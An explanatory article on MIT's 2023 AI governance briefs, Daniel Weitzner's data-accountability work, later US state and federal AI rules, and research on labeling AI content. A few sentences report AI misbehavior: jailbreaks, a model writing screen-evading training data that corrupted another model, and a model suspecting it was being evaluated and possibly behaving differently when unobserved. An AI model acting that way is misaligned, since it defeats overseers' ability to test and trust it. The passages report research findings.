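# MIT's 2023 AI policy briefs and Daniel Weitzner's work on AI accountability

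## How the briefs came about, and Weitzner's part in MIT's AI policy work

In December 2023 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) released a group of short papers on how the United States should govern artificial intelligence. In the main paper, *A Framework for U.S. AI Governance* (2023), Huttenlocher, Ozdaglar and Goldston propose relying on existing laws and agencies and adding new ones only where those are not enough. Three briefs released with it cover large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), labels for AI-generated content, and AI at work. MIT later added a fourth, on AI in schools.

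Daniel Weitzner, the founding director of MIT's Internet Policy Research Initiative (IPRI), was working on a related problem with another group at MIT. He had argued since 2007 that companies and governments should have to account for what they do with people's data, and by 2023 he was helping to build software for that purpose. He did not write any of the briefs, but the two projects overlapped in time, used similar vocabulary and shared a few people, so a reader could easily credit him with other people's arguments.

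### Weitzner's work before 2023

Weitzner studied philosophy and law and spent his early career in internet advocacy. According to the biography in MIT Science Impact's *Danny Weitzner*, he helped found the Center for Democracy and Technology and was deputy policy director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, both digital-rights groups. He also led public policy work at the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the web.

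*Information Accountability* (Weitzner, Abelson and colleagues, June 2007) set out the idea behind most of Weitzner's later work. It argued that debates over online privacy and copyright had focused too much on restricting access to information, and called for systems that let information flow, track how people use it, and make it possible to punish misuse. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, was one of the co-authors.

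A magazine version of *Information Accountability* followed in 2008. It gives the example of Alice, whose three-year-old has a severe chronic illness. She buys books about the illness online, searches the web and talks to other parents in chat rooms. When an employer later turns her down for a job, she suspects that a background check picked up her browsing and marked her family as an expensive health risk. Weitzner and his co-authors thought the harm lay in the employer's use of the information to refuse her the job, rather than in any broken promise of secrecy by the bookseller or chat service. Alice may well want other parents to know that she has an interest in the disease.

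Their model was a 1970 law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act. It lets credit bureaus collect a great deal of data about people and analyze it more or less as they like to produce credit scores, but it restricts how the results are used. Lenders and employers may use them, but marketers may not. People can see their own files and demand corrections, and a lender who refuses a loan must identify the data behind the refusal. To do the same in software, the authors wanted logs of how each system uses data, a common language for writing the rules, and tools that check the logs against the rules. They did not expect this to end abuse, and they acknowledged the paradox that protecting privacy this way means keeping more records.

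Weitzner then joined the government as associate administrator for policy at the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, as MIT LIDS's *Daniel Weitzner* records. From March 2011 to August 2012 he was the White House's deputy chief technology officer for internet policy. There he led work on the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, a blueprint (not a statute) asserting that Americans have a right to control what happens to their online data. The following year he became senior academic adviser to the Coalition for Privacy and Free Trade, which caused some surprise, as the headline of Mother Jones' *Ex-White House Official Joins Group Fighting “Excessive” Online Privacy Laws* (2013) suggests. Weitzner told the magazine that he wanted both stronger privacy laws and a free flow of information, which matches the 2007 position.

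On January 15, 2019, IPRI and another MIT program, the Quest for Intelligence, held the first MIT AI Policy Congress, with 25 speakers on seven panels. It ran alongside a two-day meeting of the OECD, the Paris-based organization of 36 countries (at that time), which was drafting recommendations on AI. Members of the OECD's expert group presented their draft principles to the audience, according to MIT CSAIL's *AI Policy Congress*. (CSAIL is MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, where Weitzner is a researcher.)

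Tom Price, a former US health secretary, said that progress depended on medical data stripped of patients' identities. MIT researchers in the audience answered that making such data truly anonymous is close to impossible. According to MIT News' *AI, the law, and our future*, Weitzner proposed agreeing on which uses of the data are permissible and which are not, because "the right way of enabling innovation and taking privacy seriously is taking accountability seriously." This is the same argument as in the example of Alice and the bookseller. He also told the *New York Times* that government has to play a role if people are to trust AI, and he said he hoped policymakers would leave thinking they could shape the technology.

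### From a House hearing to the December release

On March 8, 2023, just over three months after ChatGPT came out, the MIT computer scientist Aleksander Mądry testified before a House subcommittee. Its chair, Nancy Mace, read opening remarks that ChatGPT had written. She also cited a book on AI that Dan Huttenlocher, the dean of MIT's Schwarzman College of Computing, had written with Eric Schmidt and Henry Kissinger. Huttenlocher would soon write the framework.

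Mądry discussed what he called the AI supply chain. A few companies can afford to build general systems like ChatGPT, and many others build specialized tools on top of them, for instance to decide whom a company should hire. A bias in a general system spreads to all the tools built on it. Nobody understands well how the systems and tools interact, and when something goes wrong, it is hard to know whom to hold liable. MIT News' *MIT professor to Congress* quotes his written conclusion that AI is "not particularly well-suited for deployment through complex supply chains," though companies were already deploying it that way.

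Huttenlocher wrote the framework with his deputy dean Asu Ozdaglar and with David Goldston, who directed the MIT Washington Office. They circulated a first draft on September 26, 2023, and dated the final text November 28.

Between those two dates, on October 30, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government and directed federal agencies to work on standards and guidance. The framework's final text, dated four weeks later, does not mention the order. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation hurt MIT's proposals less than it might have, because they start from existing law, and a president cannot repeal a statute alone.

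MIT published the series on December 11, the announcement date given by MIT CSAIL Alliances (2023). In MIT EECS's *MIT group releases white papers on governance of AI*, Goldston explained the timing by saying that people at MIT were helping to create the technology and felt obliged to help with the problems it raised.

### The framework in four steps

Huttenlocher and colleagues recommend applying existing law first. If the law regulates something a person does without AI, it should regulate the same thing done with AI, and the same agency should enforce it. They name health care, law, hiring and finance, as well as government decisions such as policing and setting bail. They reason that legislators have already worked out where the serious risks are. For example, it is illegal to pose as a doctor, so a company whose chatbot poses as one should get no special treatment. They contrast this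 with the European Union's approach of writing new rules for AI from scratch.

They saw two cases where the rule fits poorly. Some laws depend on intent, which they thought AI systems lack, although the people who build and use them may have it. AI also makes some things, like mass surveillance or realistic fake video, so much easier that they thought people using it for these purposes should face stricter rules than people working without it.

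Providers should have to state an AI system's intended purposes before deploying it, because a regulator cannot tell which law applies without knowing what the system is for. Agencies could define what counts as an adequate statement, or courts could work it out case by case, which would be slower and riskier but more flexible.

Nobody can list everything that people will do with a general-purpose model such as GPT-4, so the authors propose a narrower duty for these models. The government could require providers to disclose whether they intend certain sensitive uses, such as medical advice, and to add guardrails against unintended uses. Courts could then impose heavier liability for harms that providers should have foreseen. Warnings would count only if users are likely to read them, so pages of small print would not be enough.

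The briefs recommend dividing responsibility along the "AI stack", their term for a service built from several AI systems, one on top of another, much like Mądry's supply chain. Suppose an employer screens applicants with a tool that a small software firm built on GPT-4. The software firm and the employer are the first to be held responsible for how the tool behaves, but OpenAI may share the responsibility if GPT-4 did not perform as promised. The software firm should therefore ask OpenAI beforehand how the model handles hiring decisions and get enforceable guarantees.

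Huttenlocher and his co-authors concede that their scheme assumes a legal environment in which buyers can demand such terms. A small firm dealing with one of a handful of model companies may have to take the standard contract. This assumption is the weakest part of the framework, because much of the rest depends on it.

The brief proposes that AI law make clear when users are responsible for misuse, based on a "fork in the toaster" test. Someone who sticks a fork in a toaster is solely to blame, but only because people generally know what toasters are and that electricity is dangerous. Similarly, an AI user would be to blame only if the provider had spelled out the proper uses and built reasonable guardrails against others, and the public broadly understood the technology. The employer in the example would be responsible if it used the screening tool to choose whom to fire after the software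 firm had ruled out that use and tried to block it. In doubtful cases, the provider would be liable unless it showed that the user should have known better and that it could not have foreseen or prevented the misuse.

The framework supports these measures with audits, which check a system against stated objectives before or after it goes into use. A court might treat a provider more harshly if nobody had audited its system. For problems that no existing agency covers, the framework suggests considering a new federal body with as narrow a remit as possible, perhaps with an industry self-regulatory organization doing the detailed work.

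The paper often uses "might" and "could", and it offers several routes to most of its goals, often without choosing one. Its suggested definition of AI includes any technology for making decisions or recommendations, which is broad enough to cover many spreadsheets. These are not faults in a discussion paper, but they make it hard to tell whether policymakers in Washington followed the advice.

### Who wrote the briefs

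The Schwarzman College of Computing and the MIT Washington Office ran the series. MIT's *AI Policy Briefs* lists who wrote the four topical briefs, and the December 2023 announcement lists the 13 scholars on the ad hoc committee that advised the framework's authors.

| Topical brief | Authors | On the ad hoc committee |
|---|---|---|
| Large Language Models | Yoon Kim, Jacob Andreas, Dylan Hadfield-Menell | All three |
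| Labeling AI-Generated Content | Chloe Wittenberg, Ziv Epstein, Adam Berinsky, David Rand | Berinsky, Rand |
| Can We Have Pro-Worker AI? | Daron Acemoglu, David Autor, Simon Johnson | All three |
| Proper Use of AI in K-12 Education | Daniella DiPaola, Andrés Salazar-Gómez, Hal Abelson, Eric Klopfer, David Goldston, Cynthia Breazeal | Breazeal |

The other four committee members were Sendhil Mullainathan, Manish Raghavan, Antonio Torralba and Luis Videgaray.

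Weitzner is on neither list. His nearest links to the series are through colleagues. Abelson co-wrote the 2007 report on information accountability and later the schools brief, and Torralba, who spoke at the 2019 congress, sat on the committee. The public record shows no other role for Weitzner or IPRI in the series, and no congressional briefing by him on its proposals.

On April 13, 2023, NTIA, Weitzner's former agency, requested comments on 34 questions about how to hold AI developers accountable (NTIA, *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy*, 2024). It received roughly 1,447 replies (Benton Institute, *NTIA Receives More Than 1,400 Comments on AI Accountability Policy*, 2023). None is known to be from Weitzner or IPRI, though one could go unnoticed among so many.

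### How to tell whether Washington used a brief

The best evidence of a brief's influence is a citation in a bill, rule or government report. Testimony or advice from one of its authors is weaker evidence, because officials consult professors for many reasons. For example, Jacob Andreas co-wrote the brief on large language models, and MIT scheduled him to speak to House and Senate staff on April 17, 2026 about how generative AI works and how it fails. But the announcement described an introductory lesson and did not mention the brief.

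A resemblance between a brief and a later policy is the weakest evidence of influence, as Mądry's testimony shows. His testimony and the framework both describe AI systems built on top of one another, use hiring as the example, and raise concerns about who would be liable. If he had testified in 2024, these similarities would have looked like the framework's influence on Congress. But he testified six months before the first draft circulated, and he was not on the committee.

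### What Weitzner was building

IPRI and CSAIL had founded the Future of Data Initiative, with Weitzner as a faculty co-director. On April 18, 2023, five days after NTIA opened its inquiry, the initiative released a white paper on tracing personal financial data. MIT CSAIL's announcement, *MIT Future of Data publishes a new white paper on accountability*, included approving quotations from Visa, Fidelity Labs and MassMutual. On April 25, 2024, MIT Future of Data released an early version of the tracing software, a protocol called OTrace.

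Weitzner explained the purpose with an example in a podcast for MIT CSAIL Alliances. A bank customer wants help with her taxes and tells her bank to send a year of records to TurboTax. She intends to share them once, only for her taxes, and expects TurboTax to delete them afterward. She does not want to learn six months later that the company went through them to judge her creditworthiness or to tell advertisers that she has money to spare. Banks have become good at protecting such transfers from thieves, but she has no way to see what the legitimate recipient does with the records.

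The fullest account of how OTrace would help comes from Liao, Thipireddy and Weitzner (2025), in *Data Traceability for Privacy Alignment*. Their own example is a budgeting app, but the steps fit the tax case:

1. The customer and the tax service agree on terms: which records, for what purpose, for how long.
2. She connects both the bank and the tax service to a "traceability agent," a service that keeps the records of use on her behalf.
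3. She authorizes the transfer. The bank and the tax service each send the agent an attestation, meaning a statement on the record, of what they agreed to share.
4. When the tax service collects the data, both companies attest to that as well.
5. When the tax service does something with the data, it attests to the use and the purpose.
6. When she wants the data deleted, she tells the agent, which logs the request and passes it on. The tax service then has to attest that it complied.

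Steps 3 and 4 can be checked against a second record, as in double-entry bookkeeping. If the bank reports a transfer and the tax service does not, the agent can see the mismatch. It can also see when a deletion request has gone unanswered. In step 5, only the tax service knows what it does on its own computers, so if it studies her creditworthiness without reporting it, no second record will reveal this.

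Liao and colleagues acknowledge this gap and rely on the law to fill it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can already act against deceptive business practices, and a company that promised to report its uses of data and then hid one has deceived its customers. But someone must first discover the hidden use. The scheme also assumes an honest agent and, in its main version, an honest bank. If the bank may cheat too, nearly all the guarantees depend on the threat of legal action. An attestation of deletion is only the company's word that it deleted the data.

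### Tracing, audits and AI training

In the podcast Weitzner also explained why firms might want tracing for themselves. Companies told his team that their main goal for AI was to train models on data from across the business and from outside suppliers, which requires knowing where each piece of data came from and how they may use it. A bank that doesn't know which customer records came with a "tax return only" condition cannot safely train on any of them. This is Weitzner's account of what industry partners told him, and he had a protocol to promote, but the problem is real enough. OTrace would solve only part of it, because a log can show that a record went into a training run but cannot remove the record from the model if the customer later withdraws permission.

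The 2025 paper is about data sharing in general, with banking as its main case, and contains little about AI. It appears to be Weitzner's latest publication on these questions, and no 2026 statement by him on AI policy is known.

Weitzner's approach and the framework both rely on existing law, call for someone to state a purpose in advance, and leave much of the enforcement until after the event. They differ most over audits. Huttenlocher and his co-authors know that companies can manipulate an audit, so they propose public standards for auditors. Weitzner's team had a specific reason to doubt that periodic audits are enough. In 2014 the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica harvested data from more than 87 million Facebook profiles. Facebook was then under a 2011 FTC order that required regular outside audits, but the auditors missed the harvesting. The team therefore prefers a running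 record that customers and regulators can check for themselves.

But a running record of data would help with only some of the questions raised in the framework. If the hiring tool turns down a qualified applicant, a complete record of where her data went won't show whether the tool is biased, and somebody would still have to test it. The framework, in turn, offers little to the bank customer. It treats the use of personal data as a problem much broader than AI, and mainly recommends that any solution not constrain AI more than other technologies.

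## The brief on large language models and what became of its proposals

The framework covers general-purpose models in about a page. *Large Language Models* (Kim, Andreas and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) covers them at much greater length. Kim, Andreas and Hadfield-Menell, then assistant professors of electrical engineering and computer science at MIT, concentrated on what the technology makes easy or hard for a regulator.

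The brief describes five traits of large language models that cause trouble. First, they turn text into other text, and people use text for so many things that a provider cannot list all the uses of a general model. Second, their abilities change quickly. OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public as a text-only model and added images and voice within the year, which gave people new ways to misuse it. Third, almost anyone can get a model cheaply, so regulators struggle to see what people do with it. Fourth, models behave unpredictably. They may answer two nearly identical questions differently, make up facts, or drop their safety rules when a user words a request cleverly (a "jailbreak"). Fifth, they write fluently, and people tend to trust fluent writing, even in medicine, law and finance, where they may not be able to spot a mistake. Better models may make this last problem worse, because people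 who have had many good answers are unlikely to check the next one.

### Six kinds of model

Kim and colleagues sort models by how general they are and how developers release them. A model can be general-purpose or specialized for one task, like the one that the language-learning service Duolingo uses to explain a learner's mistakes. A developer can keep a model in-house, host it for customers over the internet (as OpenAI does with ChatGPT), or let people download it and run it themselves. Combining the two types of model with the three ways of releasing them gives six categories, each with its own duties.

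| | In-house | Hosted | Downloadable |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | Disclosure | Monitor and disclose what customers use it for; guardrails against misuse; auditing | Assess risks before release; document training data and test results; disclose risks and inappropriate uses |
| Specialized tool | Follow the rules of the field; support outside audits and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system fail) | The same, plus guardrails against misuse | Follow the rules of the field; assess risks before release; document training data and intended uses |

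The columns differ because developers have more control over some models than others. A company that runs its own model in-house can control it and fix it immediately, but outsiders may not know it exists. Anyone can inspect a downloadable model, but the developer can no longer monitor its use or push out repairs, and users can remove most guardrails with a little retraining. The duties for downloadable models therefore apply mostly before release. Kim and colleagues would also make developers liable for foreseeable harm that people cause with these models.

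The rows differ because of what the developer has promised. The maker of a hiring tool has told customers what it is for, so a regulator knows which laws apply. The maker of a general-purpose model has promised very little, so the brief proposes that the developer find out how people are likely to use the model, rule out some uses, and notify regulators when it releases a new model.

The table does not quite match the rest of the text. The summary calls for a risk assessment before release by any method, but the table lists one only for downloadable models. The sparsest entry, for general-purpose models kept in-house, is the single word "disclosure." That seemed reasonable when the main worry was what customers would do, but it looks too weak now that AI companies do much of their own work with models they have not released.

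### A résumé filter, in-house and bought

If an employer trains a language model on its past hiring decisions and uses it to sort résumés, the model is a specialized in-house tool. Ordinary anti-discrimination law applies, and the employer is responsible for any breach because it both built and used the model.

A rejected applicant has no way of knowing that a language model read her résumé. Kim and colleagues suggest requiring employers to disclose their use of language models in regulated areas like hiring, and to keep a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) for a set period. An investigator could then run her résumé through the same model a year later, change only the name, and see whether the result changes.

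The employer might buy the filter from a small software firm that has written some instructions for GPT-4 and changed little else. Kim and colleagues hold that whoever deploys a general model in a regulated field is responsible for using it legally. They do not say whether the deployer here is the software firm, which built the hiring product on GPT-4, or the employer, which uses it. Elsewhere they assign responsibility to those who "develop or deploy" a specialized tool, which would cover both.

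OpenAI, by contrast, would have to monitor how customers use GPT-4 and disclose the common uses, which might well include sorting résumés. It would also have to say which uses are inappropriate and build guardrails against misuse that it can reasonably predict. If it had called hiring decisions an inappropriate use and then done nothing to prevent them, it could be liable. But the first claim for discrimination would be against the employer or the software firm. Kim and colleagues leave it to lawmakers to decide whether those two could then recover anything from OpenAI.

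### Do the old rules fit?

*Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) argues that regulators designed their tools for predictive AI, systems trained for one task, such as scoring loan applicants. Generative AI doesn't meet several of the assumptions behind those tools.

One assumption is that somebody can test the system before it goes into use. A tester can check a predictive résumé filter by running held-back past applications through it and comparing its choices with the known outcomes. GPT-4 has no single task to test, so evaluators give it sets of sample questions, and the scores are often a poor guide to how it will do a particular job. A different prompt or some extra training can change its behavior a great deal, so even a careful audit of GPT-4 would not reveal whether the software firm's filter discriminates.

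Liability is the other weak point. Courts usually hold a company responsible only for harm it could have foreseen, so telephone makers are not liable for crimes that people plan by phone. The maker of a component is also generally not liable under product law unless the component was defective, the way it was integrated made it defective, or its maker played a substantial part in integrating it. Courts can apply that test to a car with a bad brake pad, but Wang and colleagues point out that once a firm has retrained a general model for hiring, nobody can separate the model maker's work from the firm's to see which caused the harm.

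The table's two rows provide a fairly good answer on testing. Kim and colleagues would test a hiring tool's fairness on the tool itself, which has a definite task and real applicants, rather than expect an audit of GPT-4 to settle the question. Their monitoring rule also helps with foreseeability, because a company that has counted how many of its customers sort résumés would find it hard to claim that it did not foresee that use. Wang and colleagues themselves recommend regulating uses and consequences where possible, which is close to MIT's position.

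The reply is incomplete, though. Kim and colleagues still want audits of hosted general-purpose models and risk assessments of downloadable ones, and Wang and colleagues distrust both kinds of test. A duty to monitor also doesn't help separate a retrained model into its parts, so the employer and the software firm would probably still face an expensive lawsuit over who pays.

### Five advances the authors wanted funded

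Better technology would make some of these duties easier to meet. Kim and colleagues listed five advances they thought governments should promote. They believed the industry was already working on the first, because many large model developers also run search engines, but that the other four were underfunded.

The first proposal is verifiable attribution, meaning that a model would cite a real, human-written document containing the evidence for any fact it states. Chatbots that search the web now routinely give links, but the linked page may not support the claim. Models also still guess. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the test questions it could not answer correctly. The firm's October figure for Google's Gemini 4 Argon was 4%, so a much lower rate is evidently possible.

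Hard-to-remove watermarks would let a search engine recognize machine-written text even after another model has reworded it. Google watermarks text from its Gemini models by slightly shifting word choices in a pattern that software can detect. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri et al., 2024) describes the method. Google warns that thorough rewriting or translation can greatly weaken the watermark, so the method falls short of what Kim and colleagues asked for.

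They used "guaranteed forgetting" to mean removing information from a model so completely that no prompt could bring it out and nobody could recover it from the weights. They had in mind bioweapon instructions, private details and copyrighted text. A promising alternative is never to teach the model the information. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered dangerous biology out of the training data, and the resulting models resisted 10,000 steps of further training meant to put it back. The models could still use such information if someone supplied it in the prompt. Filtering also can't remove a person's details from a model that has already been trained.

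Guardrails leave the information in place and stop the model from using it in certain ways. This is sometimes better than making the model forget it, because a model that moderates comments has to recognize racial slurs but should never write them. The brief's authors hoped for guardrails that would also hold when a customer trains the model further on its own data, which remains difficult. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic had Claude write training data that would pass a safety screen and still corrupt a small model. With enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by writing fiction and role-play.

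The last advance, auditability, is partly social. Kim and colleagues wanted models that are easier to inspect, rewards for outsiders who find flaws before criminals do, and standards for what counts as a proper audit. Access has improved most. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced employee-like access for six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. Meanwhile, the models have become harder to test. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such a model might behave differently when unobserved.

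### Two ways to bring the rules in

Kim and colleagues offer two ways to regulate while the technology is unfinished. The government could allow imperfect models now but require providers to warn users about them, and it could announce that stricter rules will apply after a set number of years. For example, it might eventually require models to give a source for every factual claim. They cite as precedents a 2007 energy law that raised fuel-economy standards for cars in steps and the rule on backup cameras, which the highway safety agency announced four years before it took effect.

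The other way is to offer lighter duties, such as fewer audits or reduced liability, to providers that voluntarily adopt safety measures. The precedent is an arrangement in which landowners agree to protect endangered species and the government agrees in return not to impose certain restrictions on the land. The authors expected a mixture of the two approaches to work best.

Both precedents make the proposals look slightly more practical than they were. Carmakers already knew how to build a backup camera when the government required one, but nobody knew in 2023 how to make a model give a source for every claim. A regulator that sets a deadline for something not yet invented may have to postpone the deadline. Lighter duties are a useful incentive only if the normal duties are heavy, and in 2023 US law placed very few on model developers as such, so there was little to offer in exchange.

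### Audits and an industry regulator

In the framework, Huttenlocher and colleagues suggest that audit standards could be set by either the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology or a nonprofit like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of listed companies. Their model for an industry self-regulatory organization is FINRA, which regulates US brokers under government supervision.

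The briefs also explain why one audit is not enough. An audit before a hiring tool goes into use can catch problems early, but the test candidates may differ from the people who apply. An audit afterward uses the real applicants, but the auditor needs confidential records. Much of what Washington and the states have done since 2023 concerns such audits, so they are the natural place to look for the briefs' influence.

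### NTIA and Congress

NTIA published the results of its inquiry in March 2024. *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024) recommended that federal agencies require independent evaluations of high-risk AI systems where needed, in some cases both before and after release. Alan Davidson, who ran NTIA, told reporters that audit standards could follow those of the financial sector (Communications Daily, *NTIA’s Davidson Seeks Federal Audits of ‘High-Risk’ AI Systems*, 2024). Unlike the framework, the report also proposed government registries of high-risk systems, incidents and audits.

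This looks a lot like MIT's advice, but NTIA had asked about audits in April 2023, five months before the framework's first draft, and the roughly one hundred footnotes to the report's opening chapters cite no MIT brief. The footnotes do show where some of the shared ideas came from. Goodman warns, as Huttenlocher and colleagues do, that the people in a hiring tool's data may differ from an employer's real applicants, and credits the point to a comment from the Institute for Workplace Equality. The comparison with financial audits did not need to come from MIT either, because the accounting firm PwC, which had an obvious interest in a new market for auditors, had made it in its own comment.

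In May 2024, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, a 31-page roadmap for the committees that write laws. It has no reference list and does not mention the briefs. The senators wanted existing laws to apply to AI, supported standards for commercial AI audits, and asked committees to study the different ways of releasing a model, from closed to fully open. This range of release types resembles the columns of the table, but Kim and colleagues drew on a 2023 paper by Irene Solaiman for theirs, which Senate staff could also have read.

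The senators had consulted more than 150 experts at nine forums. The economist Daron Acemoglu, a co-author of MIT's brief on work, attended one, and so did Rafael Reif, a former president of MIT. Nobody who wrote the framework or the language-model brief is on the list of experts. The last forums took place on December 6, 2023, five days before MIT released the series, although the framework had been circulating in draft since September. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that the roadmap called for few explicit guardrails. The roadmap mostly asked committees to "consider" measures, so it contained little that anyone could have influenced.

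In December 2024, a bipartisan House task force favored regulating AI sector by sector through existing agencies with expertise in each field, which is also the framework's first recommendation. This view was common by then, so the task force could easily have reached it without MIT. The research organization MITRE had given NTIA similar advice in 2023, and in April of that year four federal agencies had jointly promised to enforce existing law against discrimination by automated systems.

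### The states, the White House and Google

The states have gone further than Congress. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, with a 72-hour reporting deadline and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of these developers, beginning in 2028.

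Several parts of these laws resemble MIT's proposals. Illinois gave companies more than a year's notice of its audits, much as Kim and colleagues suggested. California requires large developers to summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, which adds some detail to an item the table covers in one word.

The differences are larger. California defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Huttenlocher and colleagues had advised against basing definitions on terms like "foundation model," which they expected to become obsolete, and preferred to define AI by what it does. Another difference is that the California and New York laws are about catastrophes. They would not help an applicant rejected by a biased filter, who would still depend on the older laws against discrimination.

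At the federal level, the outside audits are voluntary. Companies committed to them in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, 2026 ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general). Reuters (December 2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, but the framework called for public standards for the audits themselves, to prevent manipulation. People who wrote to NTIA in 2023 also worried that auditors would go easy on the companies that hire them. Both problems could affect audits under the accord until someone sets public standards for them.

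The closest match to the framework is a proposal from Google. In *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, Kent Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, proposed that an independent body, backed by industry and overseen by the federal government, set safety standards for the most advanced models and verify audits. Google would adapt existing laws for ordinary AI applications. Walker did not mention MIT in the announcement, and FINRA has been a familiar model in Washington for years, so this resemblance, too, does not show that MIT influenced the proposal.

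Google's version is also weaker because its audits would be voluntary. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, which can fine them or expel them from the business. Huttenlocher and colleagues suggested that governments might require audits for riskier uses. Google's proposal, as Walker describes it, states no penalty for a developer that declines an audit.

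## The brief on labeling AI-generated content and the experiments that followed

Under the framework, the government would require marks on all AI-made images. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2023) were more cautious in *Labeling AI-Generated Content*, a brief from the same series and date. They had some reason to expect labels to help, because fact-checkers' warnings on social media make people less likely to believe and share false posts. But there was little direct evidence about labels on AI-made images, video and audio. The nearest evidence, from news headlines, complicated the case for labeling everything, because people were less likely to believe headlines marked as AI-generated even when the headlines were true.

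A government that followed the framework could therefore make people less likely to believe accurate content made with AI. How much this matters depends on what the labels are for.

### Two purposes for a label

A process-based label states how someone made a piece of content, for example "AI-generated," whether or not it could fool anybody. An impact-based label warns that content may mislead, however someone made it. Wittenberg and colleagues wanted policymakers to decide which of these they were after (possibly both) before writing any rules, because the two labels belong on different things. These examples come from the brief:

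| | Made or edited with AI | Made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Misleading** | A computer-generated video of an event that never happened | Real footage that someone has cut to take it out of context |
| **Not misleading** | A family photo from which AI has removed strangers in the background | A photo that someone has brightened in an editing program |

Only the invented event would get both labels. The recut footage would get no process-based label, though it can do as much damage as a deepfake (a realistic fake made with AI). The family photo would get that label, and its owner might take it as an accusation. Meta ran into this problem with its "Made with AI" label. Users complained that it falsely flagged their pictures, and the company hurriedly changed the wording to "AI Info" (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025, *That's another doom I haven't thought about*).

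Wittenberg and colleagues saw reasons to use process-based labels, which describe how content was made, even though most people who call for AI labels are worried about deception. They thought that knowing where content came from might be valuable in itself. They also expected platforms to find it easier, and less contentious, to establish how an image was made than whether its message is true. And because Americans are divided over fact-checkers, some people who would reject a verdict of "false" might accept a neutral statement about AI.

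The purpose of labeling also affects what a platform does next. A platform has reason to show a misleading post to fewer people, but not to limit the reach of digital art just because the artist used AI.

### Which words people understand

Two of the brief's authors, Ziv Epstein and David Rand, had run a survey with other colleagues to find out what people take different labels to mean. Eastwood reports in *How should AI-generated content be labeled?* that the survey covered more than 5,100 people in the United States, Mexico, Brazil, India and China. Each person got one of nine terms at random, read descriptions of 20 types of content, and said whether the term applied to each.

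People associated "AI generated," "generated with an AI tool" and "AI manipulated" most closely with content made with AI, whether or not it was misleading. They associated "deepfake" and "manipulated" with misleading content, whether or not AI was involved. So adding "AI" to "manipulated" largely removed the suggestion that the content was misleading. "Edited," "synthetic" and "not real" conveyed neither idea well.

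Chinese respondents took the word "artificial" on its own to mean made by a human, whereas in English, Spanish and Portuguese it suggests automation. The difference disappeared with the full phrase "artificial intelligence." Rand advised testing labels in each country before using them there.

The survey is good evidence of how people understand the terms used in labels, but the respondents were judging written descriptions. They also said that both kinds of label would make them less confident that the events shown had really happened. People who understand "AI-generated" correctly can therefore still doubt a true story because of the label.

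### Three ways to find what to label

The simplest way to identify AI-generated content is to have users disclose it. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and LinkedIn all require this for realistic content that could mislead viewers. It takes little work for the platforms, but people who set out to deceive are the least likely to comply.

A platform can instead run software that looks for statistical traces of AI. The software usually gives only a probability that an image is AI-generated, and it may miss images from newer generators. Even a detector that mislabeled 1% of genuine photos would get 10,000 wrong in every million. These limitations weaken the argument that an image's origin is easier to establish than its truth.

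The brief was most optimistic about signed provenance records, which travel with a file and describe its history. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which drew on projects at Adobe, the BBC and Microsoft, publishes the main specification. A camera, editing program or image generator attaches a list of statements about where the file came from, how it was edited and whether AI was involved. A cryptographic signature ties the list to that file. Leica released the first consumer camera with this feature in October 2023.

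*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that using these records is optional and that screenshots and most uploads strip them out. Viewers can therefore treat a record as evidence, but they can't infer anything from a missing one. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) distinguishes a file's history from whether the file truthfully represents events. A genuine photo of a flood can have a perfect record and a caption naming the wrong city, because the record doesn't verify what people say about the picture.

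Wittenberg and colleagues knew that signed records would work only if many companies adopted the same standard, and they thought governments could mandate this. A mandate could stop platforms from discarding the records, but it would do little to prevent their loss when someone takes a screenshot.

### What the labels did to belief

The authors had already begun testing labels when the brief came out. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) report two survey experiments, conducted in October and December 2023, with a total of 7,579 Americans. By publication, they were calling impact-based labels "harm-based."

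Each participant saw one social media post with an AI-made image that journalists or fact-checkers had flagged as misleading. Some saw the post without a label, and others saw it with a small banner under the image. Participants then said how likely they were to share the post or interact with it in other ways, did an unrelated task, and rated how much they believed the post's claim.

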